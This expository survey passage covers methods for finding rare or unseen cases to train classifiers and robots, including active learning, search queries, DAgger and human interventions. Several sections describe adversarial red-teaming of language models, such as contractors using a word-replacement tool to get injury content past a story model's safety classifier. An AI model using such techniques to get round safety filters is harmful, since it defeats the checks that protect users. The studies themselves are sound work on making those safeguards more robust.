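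The results were weaker on OpenImages, a collection of 6.8 million photographs in which some of the concepts made up only one image in 50,000. There the search found about 35 per cent of the positives, and the concepts differed widely. The following table gives the average precision for five of them:

| Concept | Positives in the pool | Random labels | Uncertainty sampling, whole pool | Uncertainty sampling, neighbours only | Labels for the whole pool |
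|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citrus | 796 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| California roll | 368 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Thumb | 895 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Meal | 1,250 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Bird of prey | 712 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.91 |

Coleman and colleagues attribute part of the variation to how a concept's examples are arranged in the embedding. For California rolls, 84 per cent of the positives form one connected group, in which a search can move from neighbour to neighbour. For thumbs, the largest such group contains only 26 per cent. If all five starting examples come from one group, the search may never reach the others. It can then find hundreds of examples of one variety of the event and still miss another variety entirely.

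For meals and birds of prey, labeling randomly chosen images worked better than active learning, possibly because the existing labels were incomplete. People have checked only some of the labels in OpenImages, and the experiment counted any image without a positive label as negative. A search for images similar to known birds of prey will keep finding unlabeled birds of prey, and the program then trains on each of them as a negative example. A human annotator would presumably have labeled them correctly.

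In all these tests, the concept was missing only from the network's training labels, and the pool held at least a hundred images of it. The experiments show how to get from five examples to several hundred, but not how to find the first five. If one image in 50,000 contains the concept, finding five by random labeling would take about 250,000 labels on average.

### Starting from a dictionary example

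Hartford and colleagues reduce the starting requirement to one example from outside the pool. Their task is to collect labelled sentences for each sense of a word, and a dictionary usually prints a sample sentence for each sense. A language model computes an embedding of the word in the sample sentence and in every sentence of the pool. The system then picks sentence i with a probability proportional to

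exp(−d_i/λ)

where d_i is the distance between the two embeddings and λ determines how quickly the probability falls with distance. Once an annotator has confirmed one example of the sense, the system stops searching for that sense and chooses further cases by uncertainty.

Going through the sentences in order of distance would be simpler, but choosing them at random lets the system estimate how common a sense is in the pool, by giving more weight to finds that were unlikely to be chosen. The system stops searching for a sense when it is statistically confident that the sense's frequency is below a chosen minimum. This keeps it from searching a modern corpus indefinitely for an old sense such as "bass" meaning a fibre used in matting.

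Hartford and colleagues tested the method on 21 words in Reddit comments. They assumed that everyone in a given forum uses a word in the same sense, so "bass" would always mean the fish in a fishing forum. This assumption made some labels wrong but gave them enough data to make one sense 200 times rarer than the other. At that ratio, after 100 labels, their method was 11 per cent more accurate than labelling randomly chosen comments and 5 per cent more accurate than ordinary active learning. The test sets contained equal numbers of each sense, so a classifier could not score well by ignoring the rare one.

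Results varied widely between words. The method significantly improved results for two thirds of them and made no significant difference for the rest, including "fit". The benefit also shrank as the rare sense became rarer, because even a good sample sentence then has too many unrelated neighbours. Finding the examples seems to have been the main difficulty. When Hartford and colleagues simulated a perfect search for "bass" and "bank", fewer than ten examples were enough for 80 to 90 per cent accuracy.

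When the dictionary doesn't list a sense, the method has no sample sentence for it and falls back on random sampling. Hartford and colleagues call for ln(1/δ)/γ² random labels to find every class above a frequency γ with probability 1 − δ. For senses that occur at least once in 200 sentences and a probability of 95 per cent, that makes 120,000 labels. Far fewer are enough. At most 200 classes can be that frequent, and n random picks miss each one with a probability of at most (1 − 1/200)^n. The chance of missing any of them is at most 200 times that, which falls below 5 per cent after about 1,700 labels. This is still 17 times the budget in their main comparison.

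### Ranking the oddest cases first

If nobody can supply an example, a system can start by asking people to label the cases that least resemble the rest. Isolation forest, a widely used method, repeatedly splits the data at random values of randomly chosen features and counts the splits needed to isolate each case. Unusual cases tend to need few splits, so the method ranks them first.

Many of the oddest cases will be of no interest, but an expert's labels can help a program rank the interesting ones higher. Suppose a program scores telescope images for bright streaks and for unusual shapes, then ranks them by the average of the two scores. A satellite trail scores 0.9 for streaks and 0.3 for shape, an average of 0.6. Two colliding galaxies score 0.2 and 0.8, an average of 0.5, so they rank below the trail. An astronomer labels the trail uninteresting, and the program lowers the weight of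 streaks to 0.2 and raises the weight of shapes to 0.8. The galaxies, which the astronomer has not seen, now rank above the trail, with a score of 0.68 against 0.42.

This approach needs no positive examples at the start, but it assumes that the event looks odd in the program's features. That assumption would not hold for the fraudulent invoice from a known supplier, which looks like a hundred legitimate ones.

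*AnomalyMatch* (2025) describes a tool that lets astronomers choose which anomalies to look for, instead of collecting statistical outliers in general. It combines active learning with FixMatch, a method that also trains on unlabelled images. If the classifier makes a confident prediction for a slightly altered copy of an unlabelled image, FixMatch uses that prediction as the label for a heavily distorted copy. This helps the classifier learn more from a few labels, but it could also reinforce a confident error until an astronomer happens to see the image and corrects the label.

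In *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Cutouts from the Hubble Legacy Archive* (2025), astronomers applied the tool to small images cut from the Hubble telescope's archive. They started with three labelled objects and a large sample of ordinary and unlabelled images. When the search turned up other interesting objects, including kinds they had not set out to find, they added them to the training set. Many of the objects had no reference in the literature. The astronomers could not classify the shapes of some high-scoring objects, and they show ten examples.

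These unclassified objects are close to being events that no one knows about. Their images were already in the archive, but nobody could have described the objects in advance or named them afterwards. A person could still recognise that they deserved a closer look, and that judgement is enough to guide a search for similar objects. The number of other unusual objects in the archive can't be inferred from these finds, because a kind that resembles none of the labelled anomalies could get a low score and be missed.

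### Two scientific searches

Almukhametov, Collet and colleagues (2026), in *Argus*, faced this uncertainty while searching for small earthquakes. At a test site in Australia, engineers injected carbon dioxide underground and recorded vibrations with fibre-optic cables in two wells to find out whether the injection was causing earthquakes. In 120 days of recordings, two detection programs flagged 14.14 million signals, nearly all of them noise. An analyst spending one second on each signal would have needed more than 160 days without a break to check them all.

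The search started from 39 events that other methods had confirmed. Only four were earthquakes apparently caused by the injection. That was too few to define what such an earthquake looks like, so the team pooled them with regional earthquakes, ocean waves and strong vibrations from the surface. The program described each signal by 67 features, such as its duration and how far along the cable it extended, and ranked the unlabelled signals by their similarity to the confirmed events. In each round, an analyst reviewed 1,000 to 5,000 candidates. The analyst also named recurring types of noise, which the team could then train filters to remove.

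The catalogue grew from 39 events to 631. Ocean events increased from 7 to 309 and surface vibrations from 17 to 302, while regional earthquakes increased from 11 to 14 and injection-related events from 4 to 6. Only 2 of the 592 additions were therefore injection-related, the kind that mattered most to the engineers. An independent search that compared recordings from one of the wells with known earthquakes had missed one of them. The other occurred while that well had no data, but the cable in the second well recorded it.

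Nobody knows how many such earthquakes there were, so it is unclear whether two is a poor result. The team tested the ranking by removing one confirmed event at a time and checking whether it still came out near the top. This test shows that the program can find events resembling the known ones. An earthquake with a different pattern might be among the millions of signals that no analyst has seen, so Almukhametov and colleagues call their count of injection-related events a lower bound.

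Busse and Smith (2013) studied synapses, the contacts between nerve cells, in *Automated Analysis of a Diverse Synapse Population*. They had images of mouse brain tissue with hundreds of thousands of possible synapses and wanted a classifier for each of several proteins. One protein, VGluT3, was rare, present at about 1.2 sites for every thousand without it. A person would have had to look at more than 80,000 randomly sampled sites to collect 100 positive examples.

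Busse and Smith started with a rule of thumb instead of known positives. The tissue had been stained so that each protein glowed, and they drew the first candidates from sites where the glow was more than two standard deviations above average. A person labelled some of these, and a classifier trained on the labels then proposed more sites, half of which it predicted to be positive and half negative. The person confirmed or corrected each prediction. This procedure took about two labels for each positive, so 100 positives required roughly 200 labels instead of 80,000. Busse and Smith did not train a second classifier on randomly chosen sites for comparison.

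The classifier for VGluT3 had an estimated error rate of 11 per cent, but this estimate came from the training examples, in which positives were far more common than in the tissue. With only 1.2 positives per thousand in the tissue, a classifier that wrongly accepted just 1 per cent of the negatives would produce about eight false positives for every true one. There is some biological evidence that the classifier found real cases. Earlier research had suggested that VGluT3 occurs in a small group of inhibitory synapses, and the classifiers found both kinds of marker together at 82 sites, compared with about 43 expected by chance.

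In both searches, an earlier program had selected the candidates in the pool. Busse and Smith listed possible synapses by looking for another protein, synapsin I, which was supposed to be present in all cortical synapses. They mention reports that synapses using dopamine contain little or none of it. A synapse without the protein would be missing from the list unless it lay next to one that had it, and the system could not ask for a label on a missing synapse. Someone who knew about such synapses would have to stain the tissue differently and add them to the pool.

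## Does it help when people supply the missing cases themselves?

An accountant who reads about a new kind of invoice fraud can look for an example in the archive, get one from a colleague at another firm, or write one herself, instead of waiting for one to reach the email filter. A search query is a request for this kind of help, in which a person finds or writes a case of a given kind, or one that the model gets wrong. Unlike a label query, it can bring in cases from outside the pool. It usually takes longer to answer, though, and people can only look for things that occur to them.

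### What one counterexample is worth

A learner that can only request labels may need hundreds of them to find a short interval on a line. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated how many labels a learner needs if it can also send search queries.

Their learner keeps track of the version space, which is the set of classifiers under consideration that fit every label so far. A search query is a request for a case that all of these classifiers get wrong, together with its correct label. The person either returns such a case or replies that there is none. A case that only some of the classifiers get wrong doesn't count, because it might lie just outside the edge of one proposed interval and give no information about the rest of the line. Software can find the cases on which all the classifiers agree and let the person search only among those, so nobody has to read through the classifiers.

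The algorithm, called LARCH, also needs a list of classes of classifiers, ordered from simple to complex. For the line, the simplest class contains only the classifier that labels every point negative. The next contains all single intervals, the one after that all pairs of intervals, and so on.

Suppose the positive points run from 0.61 to 0.63. LARCH first requests a counterexample to the all-negative classifier, and the person returns 0.62. LARCH then moves to the simplest class that fits this label, single intervals. The left end of the interval must lie between 0 and 0.62, and the right end between 0.62 and 1. Each end is a threshold that the learner can find by repeatedly halving its range, so about 20 labels, ten for each end, bring the combined width of the two ranges to just under 0.001.

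LARCH approaches this accuracy in stages. It starts with a loose limit on the error and sends the person a new search query after each round of labels. If she finds no counterexample, LARCH halves the limit. If she returns one, such as a positive point at 0.2 that no single interval can cover while fitting the other labels, LARCH moves to a class that fits all the labels. It stops when the limit reaches the permitted error and she again finds no counterexample.

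If class number k in the list (counting from zero) contains a classifier that makes no errors, LARCH needs at most k + log₂(1/ε) search queries for a permitted error of ε. For three intervals and an error of 0.001, the limit is about 13 queries. The person returns a counterexample in at most three of them and has to reply, correctly, that there isn't one in the other ten or so.

The theorem therefore assumes that the person finds a counterexample whenever one exists, and that she labels it correctly. Beygelzimer and colleagues defend the second assumption by pointing out that she chooses the case herself. For example, an editor looking for hate speech that a filter missed can pick a case that nobody would dispute.

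The first assumption is harder to defend. Suppose the person knows about the positives around 0.62 but not about another group that makes up 5 per cent of the line. She replies that there is no counterexample, and LARCH stops with a supposed error of at most 0.001, although its classifier gets 5 per cent of cases wrong.

### Searching for rare web pages and headlines

In *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, Attenberg and Provost (2009) studied search queries for a company that rates web pages for advertisers, who don't want their ads to appear next to hate speech or pornography. Depending on the category, between one in 10,000 and one in 10 million pages can contain such material. In what they call guided learning, people search for examples of each class in a fixed proportion, usually half and half.

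Guided learning improved classifiers much faster than uncertainty sampling on six text collections that had between 20 and 200 negatives for each positive. When positives were removed from one collection until only about one case in 10,000 was positive, neither random nor uncertainty sampling could reliably find a single positive within 10,000 labels.

This was partly because the classifier made confident errors. On a collection of newsgroup posts, it kept confidently rating whole groups of positives as negative, and uncertainty sampling reached them only after it had used up the posts the classifier was less sure about.

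Searches also cost more than labels. On the newsgroup posts, the two methods did equally well for the same money when a search cost about eight times as much as a label. In the company's experience, crowd workers could find several hundred objectionable pages, each for only about twice the price of labelling a page. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone. The program started with searches and switched to uncertainty sampling once searches brought little improvement.

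However, these experiments simulated the search with a program that drew positives at random from data people had already labelled. Every positive was therefore equally likely to turn up, including ones no searcher would have thought of. Attenberg and Provost acknowledge that this could bias the results in either direction, because a real searcher might also return unusually instructive examples.

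Lin, Mausam and Weld (2018), in *Active Learning with Unbalanced Classes & Example-Generation Queries*, used news headlines that crowd workers had found by searching the web, 1,000 for each of four topics. The team priced a label at $0.03 and a found headline at $0.15.

At these prices, if a share p of the pool is positive, finding one positive by random labelling costs $0.03/p on average. A search, at $0.15, is therefore worthwhile when p is below 20 per cent. At 2 per cent, random labelling costs $1.50 per positive, ten times the price of a search, and at one in 1,000 it costs $30.

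Nobody knows p in advance, so Lin and colleagues wrote a program that estimates the cost of a positive from each method as it runs. It picks the cheapest method, with a bonus for methods it has rarely tried. In a test with 999 negatives for each positive, the program began with labels because they were cheap. When these produced almost no positives, it switched to searches, and once the classifier had learned from the results, it went back to labels.

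Lin and colleagues report that this beat Attenberg and Provost's mixture by 14.3 points on a measure that combines accuracy and cost. Their results section gives this figure as the average gain, but their abstract gives it as the maximum. The gain is still notable because the workers took headlines from anywhere on the web, so their headlines differed from those in the test. But health and business news are rare only in this experiment, where the team controlled their share of the pool. Anyone can think of a health headline, so the task didn't test whether people can find something obscure. The program also treats all positives as equally valuable, and would keep buying nearly identical headlines.

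*ICE* (Simard, Chickering and colleagues, 2014) describes a third system, a Microsoft tool that lets one person do all the work of building a classifier. The user searches a large collection of web pages, labels the results, and sees a new classifier within seconds. The user can also define features, such as a list of kitchen utensils. Team members built classifiers for three categories, which the researchers compared with classifiers trained on 330,398 existing labels. Recall in the table is the share of a category's pages that the classifier finds when 80 per cent of the pages it picks are correct.

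| Category | Share of all pages | Hours of work | Labels with ICE | Recall with ICE | Recall with 330,398 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 8% | 6.9 | 767 | 90% | 93% |
| Mathematics | 6.5% | 5.4 | 588 | 31% | 50% |
| Video games | 1.7% | 2.6 | 406 | 43% | 82% |

A day's work produced a cooking classifier that came close to the result of 330,000 labels, but the video game classifier found only about half as many pages as one trained on that many labels. The person who built it didn't know that "clan" can mean a group of people who play together, so it missed a number of pages about clans. This is the gap in LARCH's first assumption, and it appeared even for a popular hobby. The users' word lists were also part of the problem, since the same labels gave better results with a standard set of 10,000 words and phrases as features.

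Simard and colleagues expected that people may overlook some cases, such as the cuisines of some countries when building a recipe classifier, so ICE also selects pages for the user to label. A user who would never think to search for clans might recognise a page about them when shown one, but ICE would not select that page if the classifier were confidently wrong about it.

### Paying people to find confident errors

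Searching for more examples of hate speech mostly turns up pages that a classifier already recognises. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) instead paid people to find hate speech that the classifier missed. Checking random pages rarely finds these misses. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier misses 5 per cent of those pages, a reviewer has to read about 20,000 pages to find one miss.

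The team needed several attempts to get the incentives right. Workers received one cent for every five web addresses and up to 50 cents for a page that trusted reviewers confirmed the classifier had got wrong. At first, workers had to wait for this review, sometimes for hours, to learn how well they were doing. When the team let them see the classifier's output immediately, they submitted the errors that were easiest to find, harmless pages flagged as hate speech. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong. The team then made separate tasks for these errors and for hate speech that the classifier missed. It also tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence, so that a wrong classification made with full confidence paid the most.

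Under the final rules, the classifier had mislabelled 27 per cent of the pages that workers submitted for hate speech, compared with 9 per cent of a sample that reviewers checked in the usual way. For pornography and other adult content, the figures were just over 25 and 16 per cent. A quarter of the errors that workers found were offensive pages that the classifier had labelled harmless with 100 per cent confidence. However, these percentages don't show which method is cheaper, since a worker may look at many pages before submitting one.

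Attenberg and colleagues also checked whether the errors had anything in common. They trained a new classifier only on pages that the original had got wrong, and it learned to tell the offensive ones from the harmless ones fairly well, so the errors did follow patterns. But a classifier trained on the errors the workers found did poorly on errors from the reviewers' sample, and vice versa, so each method found errors that the other missed. The team did not test whether adding the workers' pages to the training data improved the original classifier, but they warned that too many extreme cases could damage it.

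Workers might find more if they knew where to look. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a program that learns readable rules approximating how a model reaches its confident predictions. Each worker then gets one of these rules to challenge. For the email filter, one rule might be that mail from a known supplier is honest. An accountant who read it would probably think of thieves sending email from a supplier's stolen account, even if she had never received such an email.

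### Writing cases that defeat a model

In adversarial data collection, people try to write new cases that make a model fail, and the model responds as they work. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Adversarial NLI* for a task in which a language model must decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. One passage told of a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This statement follows from the passage, but the model answered that it neither followed from the passage nor contradicted it.

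The team collected three rounds of cases. After each round, they trained a stronger model on the new data for the next group of writers to attack. The share of attempts that produced a confirmed error fell from 18 per cent in the first round to 8 per cent in the second and 9 per cent in the third. The average time per confirmed error rose from 3.3 minutes to 5.9 in the second round, then fell to 4.7 in the third.

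Nie and colleagues also trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on growing amounts of this data. The table gives its accuracy on new cases from each round. Guessing would score 33 per cent.

| Training data | Round 1 cases | Round 2 cases | Round 3 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier data sets only | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| Plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
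| Plus all three rounds | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |

BERT's score of zero is by design, because the first test consisted of cases it had got wrong. Each round of training data raised accuracy on that round's own cases by at least 12 points, but on later rounds by about 4 points at most. Writers in the later rounds were trying to fool a stronger model, RoBERTa, and in the third round they also worked with news, fiction and court transcripts.

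The experiment also casts doubt on LARCH's second assumption, that people label their counterexamples correctly. Over all three rounds, the model's label differed from the writer's in 18.5 per cent of attempts, but other workers confirmed the writer's label in only about half of those attempts. An editor looking for hate speech can choose an obvious example, but a writer who earns a bonus when the model fails has a reason to choose borderline cases, where the model's label may be correct.

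### Does the benefit extend to other cases?

A company could also pay people to write ordinary examples that aren't meant to fool a model. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran a randomised study to find out which kind of data is better for training. Workers wrote five questions about the opening of a Wikipedia article and marked each answer in the text. The researchers randomly assigned some workers to write any questions they liked and others to write questions that would fool one of two models. Everyone received $0.75 for five questions, and those in the adversarial groups got another $0.15 for each question the model answered wrongly. The study used 741 question writers and cost about $50,000.

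The researchers then trained some models on ordinary questions and others on the same number of adversarial questions about the same passages. On adversarial tests from earlier research, RoBERTa scored 6 to 10 percentage points higher after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on ordinary ones. The researchers also tested the models on 12 other collections of questions, most of which people had written without trying to fool a model. On 9 of these, BERT did significantly better after training on the ordinary questions, by more than 10 points on 6 of them. On biomedical questions, it gave exactly the right answer 35 per cent of the time after ordinary training and 24 per cent after training on questions that had fooled it.

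This may be because workers trying to fool BERT asked different kinds of questions. Of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when", compared with 50 of 1,130 questions that had fooled BERT. The model was probably good at dates, so workers who wanted the bonus had little reason to ask about them. They asked more questions that required numerical reasoning. This seems to have helped on DROP, a test that people had also written to defeat a model. RoBERTa scored 38 per cent on DROP after training on a random selection of questions by workers trying to fool BERT, including failed attempts, and 24 per cent after training on ordinary questions.

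The disadvantage shrank when the team added the new questions to the original training data instead of using them alone. Both models are old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current ones would do. The effect on the workers may last longer, because people who earn money for errors will look for whatever errors a particular model makes. If a company already knows that its training data has no examples of a certain kind of fraud, asking people for those examples seems better than asking for anything that fools the model.

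Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, studied a single kind of failure. A language model continued short stories, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which a character got hurt. Contractors wrote passages containing injuries that the classifier missed. In a later round, they used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

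The classifier was harder to defeat after training on these examples. Contractors with the tool needed 26 minutes on average to find a failure, up from 13, and those without it needed 44 minutes, up from 20. The remaining failures also tended to be less blatant, with injuries that the text implied but didn't describe. At 26 minutes each, one person could still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day.

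The training made no visible difference on ordinary continuations. With a strict threshold that also blocked about a quarter of the harmless ones, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. The original classifier made so few errors that this test could hardly have shown an improvement. We therefore know that the classifier became harder for these contractors to fool, but not whether it would catch more injuries in stories by writers who weren't trying to fool it.

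### Can a program supply the cases instead?

Ziegler and colleagues also used GPT-3, a large language model, to expand their set of handwritten examples. GPT-3 paraphrased each example many times, and the team kept 5 to 10 versions that the classifier rated as harmless. This turned about 1,500 training examples into 12,500 more. But when people labelled the paraphrases, they found injuries in only 21 per cent, compared with 46 per cent of the handwritten examples and 62 per cent of those written with the tool. The classifier had apparently been right about the other paraphrases. If the team had given each paraphrase the label of its original, most of the injury labels would have been wrong.

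A program can also suggest rules that label many cases at once. *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* (Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano, 2024) starts with an expert's label for one text, such as a negative restaurant review. A pretrained language model fills the gap in "Overall, the experience is ...", perhaps with "terrible". The program then proposes a rule that labels a review negative if the model suggests "terrible" for it. If the expert accepts the rule, it labels all such reviews, even if they share no words.

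On six data sets, ten requests for feedback on texts and rules gave better results than active learning with a hundred labels. Asking about both was worthwhile even when judging a rule took up to nine times as much effort as labelling a text. But the program only proposes rules that cover a fair number of unlabelled texts and agree with the label of an example it already has. A missing event has no labelled example to start from, and a rare one may occur in too few texts for the program to propose a rule.

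Databases are another source of labels. If a database lists a person's birthplace, a program can label every sentence that mentions both the person and the place as a statement about where someone was born. Nobody has to label the sentences by hand, although some of the labels will be wrong. However, Lin and colleagues point out that this method requires a database that already contains the relation, and often there isn't one.

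A simulator only contains the cases that people thought to include. Once engineers have added trams to a driving simulator, it can safely generate thousands of encounters with them, at every speed and in all weather. But if the engineers get the braking distance wrong, every example will contain the same mistake.

A language model can fill some of these gaps because its training text describes far more events than any one company has recorded. If asked for examples of invoice fraud, it could probably describe a stolen supplier account and write 200 emails that a thief might send from it. The accountant would then only have to check them, which is easier than thinking of the fraud herself. But the emails might differ from real ones in ways that matter, for instance by being more polite, and the filter could then learn to recognise the model's style instead of the fraud.

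The accountant's contribution is most useful when the information is recent, local or a matter of judgement. If the bank rang this morning to say that thieves control a particular supplier's account, a language model won't have that information unless someone provides it. It also can't determine what the company wants to count as fraud. Simard and colleagues give the example of someone building a classifier for book reviews who finds that it also picks out reviews of magazines. If she decides that these belong in the category, some of her earlier labels are wrong.

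## Can a person who takes over teach a robot or a car what it has not met?

People can only write or search for cases they think of, but someone watching a system run can also respond to cases nobody thought of. For example, the safety driver in a self-driving car can brake when the car meets its first tram. Her takeover counts as an intervention if engineers then use a recording of it for training.

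### Why copying a good driver fails

A policy is the rule, usually a trained model, that a system uses to choose its next action. The simplest way to train one is behaviour cloning. An expert drives, the car records each situation and the expert's action in it, and a model learns to predict the action from the situation.

Suppose the expert always kept to the middle of the lane. If the cloned policy steers slightly too far to the right, the car ends up near the kerb, where the expert never drove. The recordings contain no example of how to get back from there, so the policy's next action is more likely to be wrong too and may take the car even further from anything the expert did. An email filter mostly avoids this problem, because letting one fraudulent email through has little influence on which email arrives next.

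One mistake by a learned policy can lead to others, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on the total. If a policy chooses the wrong action with an average probability of ε in the situations the expert meets, it can make up to εT² mistakes on average over a drive of T steps. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is up to 10 mistakes per drive. If one mistake never led to another, the average would be εT, or 0.1.

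The worst case arises because ε is an average over all the steps. If ε is 0.001 over 100 steps, the policy could be wrong at the first step in one drive out of ten and right everywhere else on the expert's path. If the car never recovers from that first mistake, it makes 100 mistakes in each of those drives, or 10 per drive on average. When the risk is the same at every step, the average is about 4.9, still nearly 50 times higher than if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes. A test on recordings of the expert's driving would not reveal these further mistakes, since the policy chooses the right action there 99.9 per cent of the time.

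### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which collects the missing recoveries. In the first round, the expert drives and the program trains a policy on the recordings, as in behaviour cloning. In the second, that policy drives. For every situation the car gets into, the expert states what she would have done, but the car carries out the policy's action. The program adds these labels to the data from the first round and trains a new policy on all the data so far. The new policy drives in the next round, and so on. Finally, the program keeps the policy that did best in a validation test.

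If the car drifts towards the kerb under the first policy, the expert labels that situation "steer left", and the next policy has an example of how to recover. Early policies may drive so badly that they reach situations that later ones never will, so the algorithm can let the expert control the car some of the time and reduce her share each round. But Ross and colleagues report that the simplest version, in which she drives only in the first round, often works best.

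Under certain assumptions, DAgger finds a policy whose cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε, plus a term that does not grow with T. Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the cost is the number of times the policy disagrees with the expert, u is at most 1, so for the same numbers the main term is 0.1 instead of 10.

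This comparison makes DAgger look slightly better than it is. In the bound for cloning, ε is the error rate in the expert's situations, while in the bound for DAgger it is the error rate in all the situations the successive policies reached. Those include the kerb and are probably harder. If the error rate in those situations is 0.005, DAgger's bound rises to 0.5. The advantage also depends on whether the expert can recover from a mistake. If one wrong action can send the car off a bridge, u may be as large as T, and DAgger's bound is then no better than the one for cloning. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have as a function of their parameters.

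DAgger adds situations that the policy's own mistakes cause. The car reaches the kerb by steering there, so a few rounds of driving on any road will probably produce examples. But steering errors can't produce a tram in a city without tram lines, so the expert can label trams only if someone runs the training where there are trams.

### Is interaction necessary?

Foster, Block and Misra argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that the gap between copying and interaction is smaller than researchers had thought. They analyse behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, the same loss used for the email filter.

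Their main argument is easiest to follow when the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and there is a finite list of candidate policies that includes the expert's own. Training then selects a candidate that matches the expert at every recorded step. Suppose a candidate would differ from the expert at least once in a share q of drives. The chance that it matches the expert in all n recorded drives is (1 − q)^n, the same formula as for missing a rare event in a random sample.

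With a million candidates and 1,700 recorded drives, the chance that some candidate with q above 1 per cent matches every drive is less than 5 per cent. The trained policy will therefore almost certainly stay on the expert's path in at least 99 drives out of 100. Even if it makes 100 mistakes in the remaining drive, it averages only one mistake per drive. This bound grows in proportion to T instead of T². Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, interactive methods such as DAgger cannot do better.

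The result is compatible with the example of 10 mistakes per drive, because Ross and colleagues start from a given error rate, whereas Foster and colleagues start from a given number of demonstrations. The policy in that example goes wrong at the first step in one drive out of ten, so it would have almost no chance of matching 1,700 recorded drives.

In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the difference between the copy and the expert did not increase with the length of the task, once the rewards were put on a common scale. The experts were programs. When an expert sometimes acts differently in the same situation, the number of mistakes can still grow with T² unless it is possible to recover from them. Foster and colleagues also think interaction probably has practical benefits that the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain.

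Neither theorem helps much with an event missing from the training data. If none of the 1,700 drives included a tram, candidates that brake for trams and candidates that ignore them match the recordings equally well, and the theorem doesn't determine which of them training will select. It guarantees only a low average number of mistakes on drives like the recorded ones, where trams are too rare to affect the average. The guarantee no longer applies once the car moves to a city with trams.

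### Robots that people correct as they work

DAgger is awkward for human experts, who have to say how they would steer while the car does something else. In HG-DAgger, the supervisor instead decides when to take over and then controls the robot. *UniIntervene++* (2026) contrasts this with ThriftyDAgger, in which software decides when an intervention is needed, based on how novel and how risky the situation is. When an event is missing from the training data, a person may recognise a danger that the software has no measure for, but she has to watch the whole time.

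Both methods train the robot to copy what the person did, which works badly if she was clumsy. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from rewards, can avoid this. According to *UniIntervene++*, a method called RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward. The person then only has to notice that something is going wrong, and her actions don't have to be close to the best ones.

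HIL-SERL, the method presented in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also learns from the corrections themselves. It keeps one store of demonstrations and another of the robot's own experience, and adds each corrective action to both. The robot can then use a correction as an example to follow and learn from its result, as it does with its own attempts.

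In late 2025, the company Physical Intelligence applied a related idea to a large model, the policy, that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *π∗0.6* (2025) describes training that starts with demonstrations of many tasks. A second model, the value function, learns to estimate how well a task is likely to go from a given point. The program then marks each recorded action by whether it turned out better than this estimate, and the policy trains with the mark as an additional input. When the robot works, the program sets the mark to "better". The policy can train on failed attempts because it learns from the marks which actions belong to them. For an object unlike anything in the recordings, however, the value function would also have to guess, because its estimates are based on past experience.

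A takeover does not show which earlier action caused the trouble. *OopsieRecover* (2026) therefore saves a fixed number of steps from before the takeover as evidence of what went wrong, and the person's actions as evidence of what she preferred. The person also describes the correction and assigns it to a type. The program then infers one objective from all corrections of the same type, so a lesson about gripping too hard, for example, could carry over from a cup to a bottle. A single recorded movement would not show whether the problem was the force, the angle or the cup. However, the person can assign a type only to a failure that has already happened.

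*UniIntervene++* trains an agent to intervene. The agent learns when to take over, what to do and when to hand control back, and a human can still take over if needed. This could greatly reduce the human supervision needed for familiar problems. When a problem is unfamiliar, the agent may have no more experience of it than the policy it supervises, so human help would be most needed then.

*ReF-HIL* (2026) illustrates how researchers test such methods. A robot arm learned five tasks, including precise assembly and handling deformable objects. For each task, it started with 20 successful demonstrations, then practised while a person corrected it with a hand controller. The researchers compared their method with HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and a third method, measuring how often the robot succeeded on its own, how much people intervened and how efficiently it worked.

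These are measures of how quickly people can help a robot master the task it is practising. During practice, a robot may go wrong in many ways that the 20 demonstrations did not show, and the corrections supply the missing examples, as in DAgger. To find out what the corrections teach about missing events, researchers would have to exclude one kind of trouble from practice, such as a part breaking in the gripper, then test whether corrections for other kinds help the robot handle it.

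### A model that learned to intervene

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) came closer to such a test. They asked whether a system can learn by trial and error without a single disastrous mistake if a person blocks its worst actions and a model later takes over the blocking.

Researchers trained agents to play three Atari games and defined a catastrophe for each one. The catastrophe was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. One of the researchers watched a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, he replaced its action with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. A second model, the Blocker, then learned to imitate his decisions and supervised the agent at full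 speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Agents without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the researcher and then the Blocker in charge, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not trained with, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

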